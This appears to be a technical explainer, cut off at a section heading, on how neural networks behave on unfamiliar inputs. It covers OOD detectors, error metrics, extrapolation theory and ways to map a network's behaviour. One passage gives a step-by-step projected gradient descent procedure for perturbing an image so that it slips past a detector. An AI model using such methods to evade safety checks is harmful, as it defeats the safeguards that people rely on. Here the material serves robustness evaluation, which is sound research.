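# Out-of-distribution behaviour in neural networks: how to map it, how to control it, and what an adversary changes

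## What out-of-distribution behaviour is, and why it matters who chooses the input

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using examples. The trained network gives an output for every input of the right format, including inputs unlike any of the examples. Its behaviour on these unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution behaviour, and it matters wherever someone acts on the output. After release, a medical classifier or a car's vision system will receive images unlike any its developers collected, and its outputs for those images will have the same form as its outputs for familiar ones.

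If a classifier that sorts photographs of animals into ten classes, such as dog, cat and horse, is given a photograph of a car, its output cannot indicate that none of the classes fits. Its last layer, usually a softmax, converts ten raw numbers z₁ to z₁₀ into ten percentages that add up to 100, by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The classifier therefore labels the car as an animal, possibly with a high percentage. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute such high confidence to the exponential function, which turns small differences between the raw numbers into large differences between the percentages.

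### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution over pairs of input and correct answer. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from that source, like a new horse photograph from the same collection. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this field, defines a source as OOD if some region of inputs can be chosen to contain as much of that source's probability as one likes and practically none of the training distribution's. Cars meet this definition for an animal classifier. Real collections overlap more than the definition allows. The benchmark uses the image set Tiny ImageNet as OOD data for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but only after removing 1,203 images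 that overlapped with CIFAR-10.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how far they are from the training data. Near-OOD inputs, as *COOkeD* (2025) defines them, belong to a new class but otherwise look like the training data, while far-OOD inputs also look different. If the animal classifier has no class for deer, a deer photograph is near and a scanned page of handwriting is far. The car falls in between, and the boundary is partly convention. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, bottles and apples count as near for CIFAR-10, and digits, textures and scenery count as far. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

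Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that does not change the right answer to each input. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes it as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the distribution of answers given the input, stays the same. The usual example is a blurry photograph of a dog. That survey counts the photograph as OOD, whereas *COOkeD* and Zhang and colleagues count it as ID, because the classifier has a class for dogs and should use it. The broad sense of OOD, which includes the blurry dog, is more useful for safety, since a network can get that input wrong too. But most published detector scores use the narrow sense, in which a detector that rejects the blurry dog has made an error. When Zhang and colleagues mixed such images into the ID set, every method they tested had serious trouble.

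### What training leaves open

Training lowers the risk R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] of a function f, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong an output is and E is the average over the training distribution. An input that this distribution never produces adds nothing to the average, so the classifier can label the car a horse, label it a cat or split its percentages evenly without changing R. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that the learning objective does not constrain behaviour outside the training distribution.

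Testing a network on held-out data does not show how it will behave out of distribution, because the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare training to solving a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Many solutions fit equally well, and the procedure returns an arbitrary one. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they found that networks with matching test scores behaved very differently on other kinds of input.

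Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The runs started from identical parameters and differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. On held-out audiobook speech, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook score had the worst score. A model four times as large, trained with three seeds, showed the same pattern more weakly (0.06 points against 2.66). This is a fairly mild shift, since both collections are English speech. On inputs further from the training data, the architecture and the loss still push outputs in particular directions, so the outputs are not pure chance, but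 nobody chose those directions for safety.

### Mapping and controlling

Mapping and controlling this behaviour are separate jobs. Mapping means finding out what a given network does on unfamiliar inputs, including which label the car gets, with what confidence, and whether a second training run gives the same result. The stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, which probe a network with specially designed inputs, are a form of mapping. Controlling means making the behaviour acceptable. A developer can add a rule that recognises unfamiliar inputs and triggers a fallback, in which the system abstains, asks a person or takes a safe default action. The developer can also train the network itself to give cautious outputs on such inputs.

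Mapping and control can each be done without the other. A system can reject an image of a car without anyone knowing which animal its classifier would have named, and even a thorough map leaves the network unchanged. But control without mapping is risky, because the developer has no estimate of how often the rejection rule fails.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the convention that a high score means the input is familiar. The system accepts the input if S(x) ≥ τ and otherwise treats it as OOD, which may trigger a warning or call in a person. The simplest score, a baseline proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the highest probability the classifier assigns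 to any class. A detector that uses this score is called post-hoc because it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

The choice of threshold is a trade-off. A high τ stops more cars and also refuses more animals. Two numbers describe a detector's performance, and most papers report both:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random animal photograph scores as more familiar than a random car photograph. It does not depend on τ. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.
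- FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of cars that get through when τ is set so that 95% of animals get through. Lower is better.

A score can have a respectable AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. Stoica and colleagues tested one of the simpler scores on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set. Its AUROC was about 83%, but its FPR95 was about 62%, which means that more than half of the CIFAR-100 images passed as familiar at that threshold.

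Comparing FPR95 across papers requires checking which class each paper treats as positive. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Read literally, their FPR95 is the share of animals refused when the detector catches 95% of cars, which differs from the quantity defined above. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

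Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is a car, and the detector has the FPR95 of 62% just mentioned. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are cars, and the detector refuses 38 of them. It also refuses 5% of the 99,900 animals, or 4,995 photographs. Fewer than one in a hundred of the refused photographs show a car, and a person who has to review them all may soon stop looking closely.

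### Who chooses the input

All these figures apply to test images drawn at random from some collection. Once a network is in use, an unfamiliar input can reach it in three ways, which call for different measures of safety.

When an input comes from nature, nobody chose it to cause a failure, but the consequences can still be grave. Karunanayake and colleagues describe one such case, a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the driver died.

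A weak adversary wants the system to fail but has only a few tries and no inside knowledge. An example is a spammer who sends a handful of variants of a message to see which one gets past the filter.

A strong adversary knows the network and its defence, can compute gradients through both and can try as often as they like. A threat model is a set of assumptions like these about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses a threat model typical of current work, in which the attacker has access to the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients, but cannot interfere with training. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies assuming this much knowledge by citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer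 should not count on keeping the method secret but may rely on a small, easily replaced secret such as a key.

Most studies also limit how much the attacker may alter an image. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel move by eight steps, about 3% of the range. The standard attack within such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a common yardstick. To get the car past the detector, an attacker proceeds as follows:

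1. Start from the car photograph, or from a random point within the radius around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the detector's score, which gives for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the score.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the score.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed further than ε back to the limit, and return to step 2.

Each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ))), where S is the score and Π pulls the image back within the allowed distance of the original. An attacker can also lower the score of a horse photograph so that the system refuses it, or raise the classifier's loss instead, so that it mislabels the horse. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not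 do much better.

Running PGD once is not enough to show that a defence is sound, because the defence may spoil the gradients PGD relies on without removing the damaging inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to use adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence after studying how it works. They also concede that the limit on pixel changes is artificial, since an attacker who wants a car classified as a horse may be free to repaint half the picture. They defend keeping the limit because a system that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom.

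### One failure in a million

When no adversary chooses the inputs, the risk depends on the average failure rate, weighted by the harm each failure does. Suppose the animal classifier and its detector together fail on one in a million natural inputs. The chance of at least one failure among 100,000 independent inputs is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. A service that handles 100,000 images a day would see a failure roughly every ten days, which is tolerable in a photo album but perhaps not in a braking system. A developer who tests 100,000 random inputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

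Someone who searches by following the gradient doesn't have to rely on chance to find a failure. Jung and Szyller use 20 PGD steps in their tests, which require 20 gradient computations regardless of the failure rate. The search succeeds if some failure lies within reach of the starting image and the gradient leads towards it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and named the altered images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. They described these inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Networks still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly after random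 noise had made them hardly readable, but classified none correctly after changes found by search that were less than a tenth as large.

Failures can be very rare among random inputs and still lie close to a typical one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points. But PGD, a gradient-based search, found errors without leaving the spheres, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

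They also proved that, for any classifier that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For one error in a million and n = 500, this limit is roughly 0.21. Even errors this rare therefore lie close to almost every point on the sphere, however they are arranged.

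The result does not carry over directly to photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that geometry of this kind probably does not explain real adversarial examples by itself. Errors were avoidable even on the spheres, since a simpler network with an unlimited supply of training points learned the task perfectly. For photographs too, though, a random test that finds no errors gives little information about how close the nearest failure is.

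Against a strong adversary, the loss that matters is the one on the worst input the adversary can reach. The ordinary measure, E[L(f(x), y)], averages the loss L over inputs as they normally occur. The robust measure, E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], averages the largest loss that any change δ no larger than ε can cause for each input. This is still an average over starting images, and an attacker who can also choose the starting image will pick the most vulnerable one. As Jung and Szyller point out, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. The worst case is also much harder to measure. A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate an average fairly well, but the exact maximum usually can't be computed, and a failed attack doesn't rule out that a different one would succeed.

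Search can also find failures efficiently without gradients. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a learned predictor of failure that steered tests of simulated driving and humanoid walking towards risky starting conditions. It found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

For a weak adversary, the number to estimate lies between these extremes. Even an ignorant attacker will send odd pictures on purpose. If the system fails on 1% of odd pictures, a hundred tries have about a 63% chance of success, and five tries about 5%. By comparison, a hundred random draws from natural inputs would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting a one-in-a-million failure. The developer therefore needs to know the failure rate on the inputs such an attacker would think of sending, and to cap how many they can send.

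## How networks extrapolate beyond their training data

Training does not constrain a network's output on unfamiliar inputs, but researchers have found two regular patterns in it. As inputs move away from the training data, a classifier may become almost certain of some class, or its output may drift towards a fixed average, which is often cautious. These patterns seem to contradict each other, and the difference matters because a detector that relies on low confidence can only work where confidence falls.

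### Why confidence can rise without limit

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, the whole network is an affine function f(x) = Vx + a, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The places where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of linear regions, each with its own V and a. Every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this structure.

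Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used it to prove that scaling up almost any input eventually produces a near-certain prediction. For almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α and a class k such that the classifier gives αx a probability of at least 1 − ε for class k. As α grows further, that probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, so that no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The proof has three steps:

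1. Follow the ray αx outwards from the origin. Once the ray leaves a region it cannot come back, because convexity would then place the stretch in between inside the region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray stays in a single one beyond some value of α.
2. In that last region the raw score of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. For large α the constants aₖ stop mattering, and the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ wins.
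3. The winner's lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and the softmax converts a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes, the input is already in its last region, and the constants are equal. A gap of 0.5 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. Multiplying the input by 20 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although the scaled input contains no more evidence for the class than the original.

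Adjusting the softmax afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant T, only means that the input has to be scaled T times further to reach the same confidence. A confidence threshold cannot reject these inputs either. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network behaves differently, giving each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from the data. Its raw scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points, and at that distance all the bumps have faded to zero.

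The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values can't, as Hein and colleagues point out. To test how much this limit helps, they took images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and was 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. After the researchers clipped these values to the range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still received more than 95% confidence. A limited pixel range therefore doesn't prevent high confidence on noise by itself. The test is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, though, because the clipped images are extreme (at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the random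 values end up at maximum brightness).

### Straight lines outside the training range

A theorem about the limit doesn't establish how far out the straight-line behaviour begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it begins almost immediately. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on simple mathematical functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The R² of these fits was always above 0.99.

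They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. For any direction v and any step h > 0, the difference f((t + h)v) − f(tv) approaches β·h as t grows, where the slope β depends on v and the training data. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

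Such a network can predict accurately far from its training data only if the true function is also close to a straight line in each direction. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training points covered every direction, but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. When Xu and colleagues held one input dimension constant during training, or allowed only positive values in some dimensions, the networks got even linear functions wrong. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

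*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU network that has learned x² between −3 and 3. The network reaches the edge of that range with a slope of about 6 and then continues along the line 6x − 9. It predicts about 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and about 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A trained network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, also diverged from x², returning about 1,100 instead of 40,000 at x = 200.

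Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It rescales the activations for each input to a standard mean and spread, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input by 20. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss. They proved that one layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random initialisations, bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs in ReLU networks. Small real networks behaved the same way on three one-dimensional problems, and the position of the layer made hardly any difference.

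Most transformers contain layer normalisation or something similar, so the scaling argument does not apply to them directly. The guarantee that normalisation keeps outputs bounded depends on how gradient descent selects parameters. Ziomek and colleagues show that the parameters that minimise the training loss can include some that give arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation. A bounded output can also still be highly confident, since a raw-score gap of 10 allows a confidence of 99.995%.

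### Drift towards the optimal constant solution

Photographs and texts have thousands of dimensions, and they usually become unfamiliar through their content, not their scale. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied shifts of this kind. Their hypothesis is that predictions move towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) as inputs become less familiar. The OCS is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network could not see its input:

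f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer to example i, and L is the loss. The solution depends on the loss:

- For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data.
- For squared error, it is the average of the training answers.
- For the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network predicts a mean and a spread, it is the mean and spread of all the training answers together. This spread is usually much wider than the right one for any single input.

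An animal classifier trained on equal numbers of ten animals has an OCS of 10% for each. If half of its training photographs showed dogs, the OCS would give dogs 50%, and a classifier that fully reverted to it would label every unrecognisable picture a dog. Drifting towards the OCS therefore makes a network more cautious only if the OCS is itself a cautious prediction, which a developer can influence by choosing the loss.

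Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin images, faces and Amazon reviews. They used convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for the reviews. Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others were natural, such as sketches of ImageNet classes, skin images from a different country, or reviews by different users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data and recorded the average probability it gave to the right answer for the test data. A score of 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable, and a score of 1 means they are completely distinct. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution (OCS).

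Across all three losses, datasets with a higher unfamiliarity score had predictions closer to the OCS. The Gaussian networks' predicted spread grew with the shift, so the explanation cannot simply be that outputs shrink towards zero.

A network's predictions can move towards the OCS on unfamiliar inputs and still be far from it. Hein and colleagues had reported that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's average top probability was 95% on its own test images, between 74% and 80% on four other image collections, and about 83% on smoothed noise. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as the hypothesis predicts, but stayed far above the 10% of the OCS.

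The measurements also have weaknesses. They are averages over whole datasets, so individual images may behave differently, and Kang and colleagues note that the distances are comparable only between datasets with a similar mix of correct answers. The only evidence for transformers comes from the Amazon reviews, where the researchers enlarged the shift by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident where they are wrong, so this selection probably favoured the hypothesis.

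### Why the output falls back on the biases

Each layer multiplies the incoming features φ(x) by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which is the same for every input. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions in the space of features, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions. Kang and colleagues propose that the features of unfamiliar inputs lie mostly outside them. Little of the signal then survives the multiplication, and the biases determine the output. They checked the parts of this explanation separately, in a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10:

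- The size of Wφ(x), compared with its size for familiar inputs, fell in the later layers as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. The effect built up from layer to layer.
- The share of the feature vector that lay within the main directions of W (its top singular vectors) fell as well.
- When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases remained, the output came close to the OCS.

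A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends, and so did smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

Their theoretical analysis covers deep ReLU networks without biases, trained with infinitely small steps. In wide and deep networks of this type, training pushes each weight matrix towards rank one, so nearly all the signal in each layer passes along a single direction. If an input's features have little component along that direction in any layer, the output is small. If the network has a bias in its last layer, training sets this bias in proportion to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the OCS only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the full training set, which is a necessary assumption of the theory.

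Another reason to expect the OCS in the biases is that networks learn it first. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved this for deep networks with biases but no activation functions, and observed it in convolutional networks. Early in training, the outputs for all inputs move together towards the average answer, and the network begins to distinguish between inputs only later. The proof covers the early phase and does not establish that the biases keep these values until the end of training.

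### How both results can hold

The apparent contradiction arises because a network's confidence depends on both the scale of an input and its content. In a simplified two-class network, the gap between the raw scores is αs + b, where α is the input's scale, s is the signal the weights produce from its content, and b is the contribution of the biases. With b = 0, a familiar photograph might have α = 1 and s = 10, which gives a gap of 10 and near-certainty. A photograph of something unfamiliar, with the same range of brightness, might have s = 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62%, not far from the optimal constant solution (OCS) of 50%. Multiplying the second photograph's pixel values by 20 raises its gap to 10 and makes the network nearly certain about it too.

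The experiments by Kang and colleagues mostly change the content, which reduces s, while the image format limits α. The theorem by Hein and colleagues holds the content fixed and lets α grow, so even a weak signal eventually becomes decisive. Both effects can occur in the same network. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues restricts inputs to a length of at most 1. It needs some such limit because multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by α also multiplies its output by α.

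Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results along similar lines. They expect regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation to diverge, and networks with many inputs, normalisation layers and a softmax to converge to a constant. Normalisation does differ between the two cases, but the softmax is a weaker argument because the networks of Hein and colleagues also have bounded softmax outputs, and the theorem is about how they reach that bound. *Exactness at Inference* also warns that in regression a plausible mid-range constant arouses less suspicion than an obviously excessive number. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a short informal taxonomy, likewise separates inputs that contain no usable information from inputs whose features take extreme values.

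### Inputs that do not follow the pattern

*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, an earlier workshop paper by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, allows for exceptions in its title. The full paper describes two of them in an appendix.

One exception is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away. The noise made the network's internal features larger and its age predictions higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input can strengthen a learned signal as well as weaken it.

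The other exception involves adversarial inputs. The researchers altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, where PGD takes many. The altered digits were easy to distinguish from the training data, yet the predictions for them were further from the OCS than those for ordinary test digits. They also had larger features in every layer measured. A likely reason is that following the gradient aligns the features with the weights, which raises s in the formula above.

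Hein and colleagues found the same thing when they started from noise. They used PGD to change each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 of the brightness range to raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence. The average confidence rose from about 83% to 100%, though the images still looked nothing like photographs. Confidence used as a detector score had an AUROC of 3.5% on these images, far worse than guessing, because the classifier was almost always more confident about the altered noise than about real test photographs. Outputs tend to drift towards the OCS on inputs that nobody has optimised, but this doesn't prevent someone from searching for exceptions and finding them.

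### Later evidence from larger models

Work on larger models has mostly tested parts of the explanation, or related default behaviours, rather than how close the outputs come to the optimal constant solution (OCS). In the closest parallel, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had given the correct answer a low probability before fine-tuning.

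In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. On new questions, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly, the predictions approached 25% for each letter. The model thus reverted to the best constant prediction for the unfamiliar part of its fine-tuning data, not for all of it. Calculating a pretrained model's default from its overall training averages may therefore give the wrong result.

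The claim that features shrink has less support. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared 44 ImageNet models and report that unfamiliar images do not consistently produce smaller features. They write that earlier reports of shrinking features relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. Images of a single colour often do produce small features, but in several strong models feature size varied widely even among familiar images of one class. These results make feature size alone an unreliable sign of reversion, but they don't completely refute the mechanism, since a large feature vector can still send little signal through the weights if it points in the wrong direction.

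In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to continue linear functions from a few examples in its input, then gave it functions with larger coefficients than any in training. The distances between its internal representations were larger, not smaller, than for familiar functions, and the difference increased through the intermediate layers. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, representations of questions from a different test also differed from those of familiar problems. Removing selected layers reduced this difference and raised accuracy on that test from 36.7% to 44.1%. On the familiar problems, removing any layer lowered accuracy. The researchers measured distances and accuracy but not whether the final outputs drifted towards a constant, so such a drift remains possible.

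*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses a related pattern to detect harmful shifts in the data given to models that make predictions from tables. These models receive labelled rows together with new rows and predict the missing labels without further training. The researchers argue that such a model is confident about familiar rows and uncertain about shifted ones. A drift towards the OCS would usually lower a classifier's confidence too, but falling confidence could have other causes. The theorem about the detector covers only very large shifts. The researchers estimated its condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it.

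Weather forecasting is a practical test of extrapolation, because record-breaking weather lies outside the training data by definition. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes an assessment of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They mostly did better than a leading physics-based model over all forecasts, but worse on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The researchers who ran the assessment attributed this to the AI models' limited ability to extrapolate.

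*Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI models generally fail on record-breaking events, citing tests of probabilistic models, which forecast a range of outcomes. It also points out that forecasts should fall further short the more an event exceeds the old record, whether or not the model can extrapolate. Choosing cases for their extreme outcomes favours those that even a sound forecast would have underestimated. A prediction that falls short of a record is therefore weak evidence that a network has reverted to its average.

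## How to map a particular network's behaviour

Most networks drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, but there are enough exceptions that a developer has to measure each network separately. The developer first chooses several kinds of unfamiliar input, measures how unfamiliar each one is, and plots the network's behaviour against that measure. The developer then searches for inputs that make the network behave badly and estimates the rate of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

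### Choosing families of shift

Any single test set covers only one way of being unfamiliar. For the animal classifier, a reasonable selection would include four families:

| Family | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | A dog photograph with blur or added noise | Dog |
| New sources | A drawing of a dog, or a photograph from another collection | Dog |
| New classes | A deer or a car | None of the classes |
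| Noise | Random pixels, or the output of a broken camera | None of the classes |

The developer can measure accuracy only on corrupted inputs and inputs from new sources. For other inputs, the important results are whether the system rejects the input and, if it doesn't, how confident its output is.

Each family needs several members because shifts within a family can have different effects. Blur and impulse noise moved the age estimator described earlier in opposite directions, so a developer who tested only blur would have drawn the wrong conclusion about noise. New subtypes of a familiar class are also easy to forget. Kang and colleagues included two datasets in which the training and test images share classes but not subclasses, as if the animal classifier had been trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others.

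*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) sorts eight test sets for ImageNet classifiers into near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small clothing images) and synthetic (artificial images that probe specific weaknesses, such as sensor failures). The category explained 34% of the variation in AUROC across all the paper's tests, more than any other factor. Near-OOD images were the hardest, so a map that leaves them out will look too favourable.

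### Measuring unfamiliarity

The simple classifier that Kang and colleagues used to measure unfamiliarity, called a discriminator, puts these test sets on a common scale. For images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pass training images and test-set images through a ResNet18, a network already trained on ImageNet, and keep its internal features.
2. Train a linear classifier on equal numbers from the two sets to predict which set an image came from.
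3. Average the probability it gives to "test set" over images from the test set.

For text, the discriminator is a DistilBERT classifier instead. The score runs from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for fully separable ones. Step 3 should use images the discriminator did not train on, since it could otherwise score well by memorising them. As a check, held-out images from the training source should score close to 0.5.

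The score measures how easily a test set can be distinguished from the training data, which is not always how difficult the set is for the network. Kang and colleagues give the example of a test set made up of training examples that share one feature. If the animal classifier trained on horses of every colour, a test set of white horses would get a high score, although the classifier probably handles white horses well. The score also cannot exceed 1. Cars and random pixels may both score close to 1, in which case the score does not show which is further from the training data.

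### Plotting behaviour against unfamiliarity

For each test set, the developer plots three quantities against the unfamiliarity score: accuracy, average confidence and the share of inputs that lead to each action. Accuracy and confidence belong on the same chart because the gap between them shows whether a drop in confidence can serve as a warning of errors. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% while average confidence falls only from 96% to 85%, the network has become badly overconfident.

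A network's actions need a separate chart. In one task, Kang and colleagues gave networks the option to abstain. Two kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar images, but as the images became less familiar, one kind abstained more and more often while the other almost never did. Their charts also show the spread over five training runs, which is worth copying because the random seed can matter a lot.

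A developer with access to the network's internals can add further curves. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) record which connections between neurons carry unusually strong signals for each class and measure how much these patterns differ between classes. For a trained ResNet50, the average difference was 0.227 on ImageNet and 0.078 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects. The comparison is rough because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Khaitan and Banerjee offer the measure as a diagnostic for a whole network, not as a way to detect individual OOD inputs.

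Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that performance usually declines gradually as inputs become less familiar, with no sudden drop at the edge of the training distribution. If so, a few test sets, spaced from familiar to unfamiliar, can show the average trend.

The average failure rate may be far too high, or too low to measure. The least demanding aviation standard that Lohn lists allows roughly one failure per thousand hours. If every error counted as a failure, a classifier that processes ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet that standard. Confirming that accuracy by random testing would take over 100 million images without an error. Backup components can make a system more reliable than its classifier, but ordinary test sets are much too small to establish such low failure rates.

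### Searching for bad regions

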